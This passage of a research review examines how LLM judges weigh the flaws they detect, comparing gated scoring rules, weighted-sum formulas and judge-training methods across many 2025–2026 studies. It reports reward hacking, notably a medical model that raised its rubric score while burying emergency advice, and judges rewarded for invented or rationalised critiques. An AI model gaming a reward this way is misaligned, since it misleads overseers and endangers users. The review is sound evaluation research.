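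Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, put the weighting into the prompt instead. They were mainly concerned about overly strict judges, such as one that rejects a useful answer about a software feature because it omits the release date. They prompted the judge to sort the facts in a reference answer into critical, supporting and trivial, and not to penalise missing trivial facts. On 192 questions about Databricks software, agreement with human judgments was 85.9% for the original judge and between 88.5% and 95.8% for five judges with the new prompt.

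The original judge was a customised version of GPT-4o and the five others were different models, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the better results. The judge still produced the final score itself, so it could list a critical fact as missing and then discount it. Since the output already listed the missing facts by category, a program could have computed the score from them.

### Gates in use

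Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses a gate to score 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer. Each task has 15 criteria, of which five are mandatory, five are "good-to-have" and five are "ideal". The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sees the response and one criterion at a time and answers pass or fail. It never sees the other criteria, so it cannot trade off a failure on one against success on another. A formula then combines the answers:

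- If any mandatory criterion fails, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the response meets.

A response that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. If the same response failed one mandatory criterion, it would score 0. Without this rule, and with the 0.40 divided equally among the mandatory criteria, it would still score 0.70.

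Maloo argues that some professional mistakes spoil the whole work. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has previously sued an employer. If the plan includes a goal that depends on colleagues' cooperation, the engineer can later argue in court that the colleagues refused to cooperate. Good formatting and clear deadlines elsewhere would not remove that risk.

The gate changes the results a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed it on only 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. This confirms that the gate removes credit for competent work on the wrong problem. Maloo did not compare the gated scores with expert scores, so they may be no closer to what experts would give than the ungated scores are. Maloo also used only one judge.

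CL-Bench, which tests whether models can apply information supplied in a long prompt, is stricter and counts a task as solved only if the response meets every criterion. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ContextGuard* that each task has 16.6 criteria on average. When they tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B, it missed at most three criteria on 48.3% of the tasks it failed. All-or-nothing scoring gives those responses a zero, the same score as a useless response.

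In *The Confident Liar*, the judge scores a piece of reasoning from 1 to 3 on each of three qualities, for a total of up to 9. It also raises a flag if it finds a critical issue, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction, and the flag sets the total to zero. The judge decides whether to raise the flag, so it can still underweight a flaw by describing it in the critique but not flagging it.

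These three gates are design choices, and none of the three papers compares its gate with another rule. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, did test a gate, though a narrower one. Under their "hard gating", a criterion counts only if the response also meets the criteria it depends on. They trained two models with different reward rules and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

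| Reward rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR, a softer rule | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum on every benchmark for both models. Lv and colleagues argue that such gates are brittle because judges make mistakes about individual criteria, and one mistake can remove credit for several other criteria. A gate on the whole score, like the one in KWBench, might behave differently. The test measured the trained models' performance, not whether the verdicts were correct.

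### Does a better formula help?

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the choice of formula may matter little. The study used 1,500 items with criteria written by experts, kept the judge's verdict on each criterion fixed, and changed only the formula that combines them. The flat version gives each criterion an importance from 1 to 5 and adds up the weighted scores. The tree version combines related criteria into groups, then combines the groups. Each version also has a variant with a different weighting scheme. The table shows how often each formula gave the better of two responses the higher score.

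| Formula | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, reweighted | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, reweighted | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Neither grouping nor reweighting gave a consistent gain. The only improvement over the flat formula was 0.27 points, or about four items in 1,500. The formulas worked from identical verdicts, which makes the design strong. A developer who has a reasonable weighted sum is therefore unlikely to gain much by refining it.

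Such formulas often give the same verdict because a response that does better on nearly every criterion wins under any set of positive weights. The weights matter when the responses have different strengths, as A and B do in the example above. A test made up only of such pairs might show larger differences between the formulas.

This result doesn't conflict with the case for computed verdicts, because all four formulas compute the verdict. The comparison leaves out the judge's own overall verdict on the same findings, which computed verdicts are meant to replace. It also leaves out gates and equal weights. In HD-Eval, fitted weights improved on a plain average, whereas even the simplest formula here already used importance weights.

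In another experiment, Qian and colleagues compared rubric scoring with a judge's direct choice, but the criteria also changed. When a model wrote the criteria from the question alone, rubric scoring was more accurate than the direct choice on three of six benchmarks and less accurate on the other three. It was more accurate on all six when the criteria came from the researchers' own method, so the quality of the criteria seems to matter more than the formula.

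The most direct evidence against computed verdicts comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on medical questions. A judge checked each of Qwen3-4B's responses against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts on them. After training, the model's score on a medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern the main decision, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. One response from the trained model first mentioned calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters.

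The researchers found the incentive for this by editing the untrained model's responses. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then kept the criteria and changed how the verdicts were combined. Grouping the criteria, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Letting the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Here the judge's own aggregation worked better than a weighted sum, the opposite of the result in DnA-Eval.

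The difference may come from training. In DnA-Eval, the responses were fixed before anyone scored them. A model in training keeps changing its responses to increase its reward, and if the reward adds a fixed amount for each criterion met, the model can raise it by meeting the easy ones. A judge that reads the whole list may also lower its score because the urgent advice is buried, even if no criterion mentions that. The result is a reason to be cautious about using weighted sums as rewards, but it is weaker evidence against using them to rank finished responses. An LLM judge applied the physicians' criteria.

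### What a fixed rule costs

With a gate, a single false alarm from the judge is enough to give a sound response a score of zero. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and that these errors are independent. With five mandatory criteria, 23% of fully sound responses would score zero (1 − 0.95⁵). With 17, about the average number of criteria in CL-Bench, 58% would.

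Maloo instructed the judge to pass a criterion if the response addressed its substance, even imperfectly. This should reduce false alarms, but it probably also passes more real failures. Jin and colleagues judged each criterion three times and took the majority verdict, which corrects only random errors.

Judges often make errors when checking individual criteria. Qian and colleagues altered correct responses so that each violated one criterion, then had two judges check every criterion separately. One judge identified the violated criterion and no others in 27% of cases, and the other in 34%. In the rest, the judge missed the violation, reported a false one, or did both, and no formula for computing the verdict from these findings can correct those errors.

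Fixed weights also don't adjust for context. For example, a colour error matters more in the description of a missing person than in a photo album, but a fixed weight counts it equally in both. Developers can write separate criteria for each task, as in KWBench, but this takes a lot of expert work. They can also have a model propose weights for each question, but this gives some discretion back to the model.

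A criterion's effect on the total score may not match its weight in the formula. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate success from failure more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another. With equal weights, the first criterion still has four times as much effect on the total. Scoring each criterion only as pass or fail avoids this but produces many ties.

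Finally, a sum can count one mistake twice when criteria depend on each other. Suppose the rubric for the late-train response has one criterion for naming the right train and another for getting the traveller there by 14:00. The response fails both because of a single mistake.

GEAR, the softer rule that Lv and colleagues tested, deals with the related problem of credit for the right platform on the wrong train. It treats the judge's score for each criterion as a probability. For the platform, the probability that counts towards the total is

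q(platform) = p(platform) × [q(train) + (1 − q(train)) × λ],

where p is the judge's original score, q is the adjusted one, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the train is wrong. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for a strong dependency. If the judge gives the platform 0.9 and the train 0.1, the platform counts for 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25. An ordinary sum would count 0.9. If the judge is unsure about the train and gives it 0.5, the platform counts for 0.54, so an uncertain verdict on one criterion doesn't erase the credit for another.

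A person or another model has to mark the dependencies in every rubric before GEAR can use them. GEAR also doesn't remove the double penalty for the wrong train, and MQM scores have the same problem.

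## Training judges to connect reasons and verdicts

Developers can train the judge to better weigh the flaws it notices, instead of computing the verdict with a fixed rule. Most of this work concerns generative reward models, which are LLM judges that write a critique before the verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train other models.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Training usually starts from pairs of responses in which a human has labeled the better one. The judge writes several critiques and verdicts for each pair, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on the critique, even when the training data include a human's reasons for the label.

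A judge can earn the full reward for a correct verdict even when its reasons are poor. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points.

A judge that names a decisive error and still prefers the flawed response loses the reward, provided the label is correct. But the reward applies equally to every word the judge wrote, so training discourages the accurate sentence about the error as much as the wrong verdict. The judge could learn to stop mentioning such errors. And if people labelled the flawed response as better because it was longer, training would reward the judge for underweighting the error.

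*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) was an early use of reinforcement learning to train judges. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for picking the right winner and loses 1.5 for picking the wrong one, with smaller rewards for correct formatting and for scores near the reference scores. A correct verdict also earns 0.2 points if the gap between the judge's scores is at least as wide as the reference gap. This bonus discourages deductions that are too small, but the reference scores came from GPT-4, so the judge would also learn any underweighting in them. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on 78.3% of test pairs, versus 73.6% for the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on example judgments. The paper measured agreement and consistency between answer orders, but not underweighting.

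Lai and colleagues measured how often judges were right for the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of responses, then checked whether the judge's critique contained the decisive reasons. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but the critique lacked the decisive reasons for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A model trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the same model trained with rewards from RRM-32B got much worse. Two judges are too few to show that the critiques caused this difference.

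Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with failing critiques also rose, to 46.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, that share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so verdict-only training does not always make critiques worse. These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases where a judge names a decisive flaw and then picks the wrong response.

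### Multiplying the reasons by the outcome

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points, usually four or five per pair. Each judge listed its five main reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Another model then matched the two lists and scored each human point from 0 to 1 for how fully the judge had made it. Each reason could match only one human point, so a vague remark could not earn credit several times. The average score is the judge's *rationale consistency*.

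In one pair, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called "Tips". Response A left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini correctly preferred B. o3 identified both faults and gave three of the four reasons that humans gave. o3-mini gave none of those reasons, and praised B for its emoji and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

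Even the best judges reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems or errors, so the measure is close to the share of human-identified flaws that the judge also names. It therefore reflects whether a judge notices flaws much more than how heavily it counts them in the verdict.

For training, Wang and colleagues multiplied a reward for the reasons by the usual reward for the verdict:

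R = AP × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision (AP), a measure from search engine research, gives more credit for good results near the top of a list. Each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one gets a score equal to the share of matching reasons from the top of the list through that one. AP is the sum of these scores divided by the number of human reasons.

Suppose humans give four reasons and the judge lists five. If only the judge's first two match, average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.50. If only its last two match, AP is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

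| Verdict | Matching reasons | AP | Verdict-only reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | First two of five | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right | Last two of five | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Wrong | First four of five | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The product lowers the reward for a right verdict with weak reasons. In the last row, the judge puts all four human reasons first and still chooses the wrong response, a clear case of underweighting. Both rewards give it zero, the same as a judge that chose the wrong response without noticing any of those reasons, so the product adds no special penalty for underweighting.

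Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, though they don't report how often. This shows that a judge can learn to give good reasons without learning to base its verdicts on them.

The combined reward did improve verdicts. The table compares it with verdict-only training on two benchmarks:

| Judge | RM-Bench: verdict only | RM-Bench: product | JudgeBench: verdict only | JudgeBench: product |
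|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Rationale consistency began at 0.25, fell to 0.21 with verdict-only training and rose to 0.37 with the product. On a separate set of creative writing, the product raised it only from 0.239 to 0.253, so most of the improvement may be specific to the kind of data used in training. One-sided praise, in which the judge commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62% of reasons with verdict-only training and nearly disappeared with the product.

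Wang and colleagues then used the 30B judges to train another model. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, the model scored 62.0% in creative writing when trained with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% when trained with the other judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The study measured accuracy, agreement with human reasons and the trained model's performance, but it did not count flaws that a judge named and failed to penalise.

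### Asking whether the flaws justify the score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem much closer to underweighting. It describes training a judge to list the problems in a mathematical proof, then score the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. At first, the reward depended on correct formatting and on how close the score was to an expert's. Shao and colleagues noticed that a judge could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it made up the problems it listed.

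They therefore trained a second model to check both whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score, and multiplied the judge's reward by this model's rating, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a judge correctly names a fatal gap but gives the proof 0.5 instead of 0, the original reward is 0.5. If the second model also rates the critique at 0.5 because the score doesn't fit the gap, the reward falls to 0.25.

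After this training, the second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores did not become more accurate. The rating covers both invented problems and scores that do not fit real ones, so it does not measure underweighting separately.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, describes a similar check, which uses a prompt to test whether the judge's final score matches the defects it found. The developers used this check only to produce fine-tuning examples, and the finished system does not use it when solving problems.

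### Decision certificates

Checking a critique against human reasons is expensive, and a good critique may use different reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, instead treat the critique as an argument for the verdict and test the argument. Their method, DeCert, has three tests:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports the critique's claims and its conclusions follow from them.
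- **Coverage:** whether the critique addresses the important differences between the responses. A separate model lists these without seeing the critique.
- **Decision support:** whether the critique's findings add up to the verdict.

To score decision support, DeCert gives each criterion a value from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better) and takes the weighted sum. If the critique does not settle a criterion, DeCert uses the value least favourable to the verdict. The score is (1 + m) / 2, where m is the resulting margin in favour of the chosen response.

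The decision support score depends heavily on the weights. For code and science, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a critique finds that A is correct and B is wrong, but that B is better on the other three criteria. The weighted sum favours B by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so choosing B scores 0.6 on decision support and choosing A scores only 0.4, even though A is the correct answer. If the values can only be −1, 0 or 1, a small error also counts as much as a fatal one. Decision support can show whether a verdict contradicts the findings under the given weights, but not whether those weights are sensible.

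DeCert takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so a very low score on one test pulls down the combined score. Sun and colleagues used these combined scores to choose training examples. They sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses and trained the judge to prefer the best judgment to the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. When all eight verdicts were right, they ranked the judgments by their critiques alone.

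In one such case, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gave about 6.62 hours. Response B converted metres per second to metres per hour by dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and concluded that the journey takes about five minutes. Qwen3-8B preferred A in two critiques. One identified the conversion error. The other called B's answer "factually correct" and gave A's use of the standard rounded speed of light as the main reason for preferring it.

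| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the five-minute answer | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both judgments. The worse critique failed on detection because it endorsed the error. Its stated reasons did favour A, so scoring decision support could not distinguish the two critiques.

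DeCert produced more accurate judges than verdict-only training on the same source data. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. The share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 3.5 and 3.7 points, respectively.

Two other results are more relevant to underweighting. When Sun and colleagues reversed the verdicts of 2,000 judgments and left the critiques unchanged, the decision-support score fell noticeably in 95.5% of cases. This tests the scoring method, not the trained judge, and a full reversal is easier to spot than a verdict that gives one serious error too little weight. They also report that the share of reasons in critiques that were non sequiturs (conclusions that don't follow from their premises) fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. But they counted non sequiturs per reason, so the figure doesn't show how often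 the final verdict ignored a named flaw.

The coverage test depends on GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important differences for training. In a sample of 500 items, it found only 29% of the issues that people had identified, so a critique could get full marks for coverage and still miss most of what a person would mention.

### Training against named biases

Another approach is to train judges to ignore particular qualities that should not decide the verdict. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to test for 12 biases, such as favouring length, confident wording or attractive formatting. For most of the 12, they rewrote the worse response to add the misleading quality and the better response to reduce it. They then measured bias sensitivity, the share of originally right verdicts that became wrong.

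For training, they generated flawed responses that displayed one of these qualities and had the judge learn to prefer the sound response. The reward still checked only the verdict and the format. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same method, no bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
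| With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The bias examples roughly halved sensitivity. They cost between 0.7 and 3.7 points on four general benchmarks, compared with the same training without them.

In the last row, the trained judge was more accurate with the misleading qualities present than without them. If it had learned to ignore them, its accuracy should have been about the same. In the training examples, the added style always belonged to the worse response, so the judge may have learned to treat confident wording or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. That would raise its accuracy on this benchmark but lower it wherever the better response is also better presented.

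Bias sensitivity is more informative than plain accuracy because the judge had chosen correctly before the change. But some of it is ordinary instability, since the untrained judge switched 416 verdicts from wrong to right as well as 886 from right to wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured bias and accuracy but not underweighting, because they did not check whether the critiques named the flaws in the winning responses.

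In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. It first learned from example judgments with explicit rubrics, then learned to prefer sound judgments to ones swayed by answer order, length or formatting, and finally learned to give matching verdicts in single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and consistency between the two formats rose from 60.6% to 65.5%.

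Leaving out the second stage lowered agreement by only about one point, to 75.7%. Yang and colleagues say that FairJudge reduces some biases, but they report agreement, accuracy and consistency between formats, and did not directly measure the biases that the second stage targets. They did not measure underweighting either.

### Better critiques or better weighing?

None of these researchers reported an underweighting rate before and after training, which leaves open the possibility that a judge rewarded for good critiques learns to write them without changing how it reaches verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues call persuasive reasons that did not produce the decision "rationalization bias", and there is other evidence that critiques do not always determine verdicts.

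The mathematics judge fits this objection, since its critiques improved and its scores did not. The model that rated the critiques had also supplied part of the reward, so the ratings may have improved partly because the judge learned to write critiques that this model rates highly. Lai and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded Qwen3-14B only if both its verdict and its reasons were correct. Compared with verdict-only training, this reward lowered the share of correct verdicts with failing critiques from 46.9% to 29.2% on HelpSteer3, but raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.3%. Accuracy rose more on RewardBench 2, by nearly 4 points.

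FairJudge has a fast mode that gives only the verdict. Yang and colleagues report that it runs about 13 times faster with "only marginal performance degradation", so this judge can evidently reach its verdict without writing a critique. But they trained the fast mode to reproduce the full mode's verdicts, so the full mode may still depend on its critiques.

The best evidence against the objection comes from the DeCert examples in which every verdict was right, so only the quality of the critiques determined which judgment the model learned to prefer. When Sun and colleagues added these examples to verdict-only training, the share of RM-Bench pairs that Llama 3.1 8B judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. Training on better critiques apparently changed the verdicts too. The added examples also increased the amount of training data, and a comparison with the same examples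 ranked at random would show how much that contributed.

Critiques also responded better to the evidence after DeCert training. When the researchers changed an important fact in a response, Llama updated the assessment in its critique in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the critiques reflect how the model decides.

Even if the critiques did make verdicts more accurate, that would not show that the judge had learned to give more weight to the flaws it notices, because the improvement could come from better detection alone. The gains in rationale consistency suggest that it does. To test whether the weighting changed, researchers would need to compare the judge's underweighting rate on the same planted errors before and after training.
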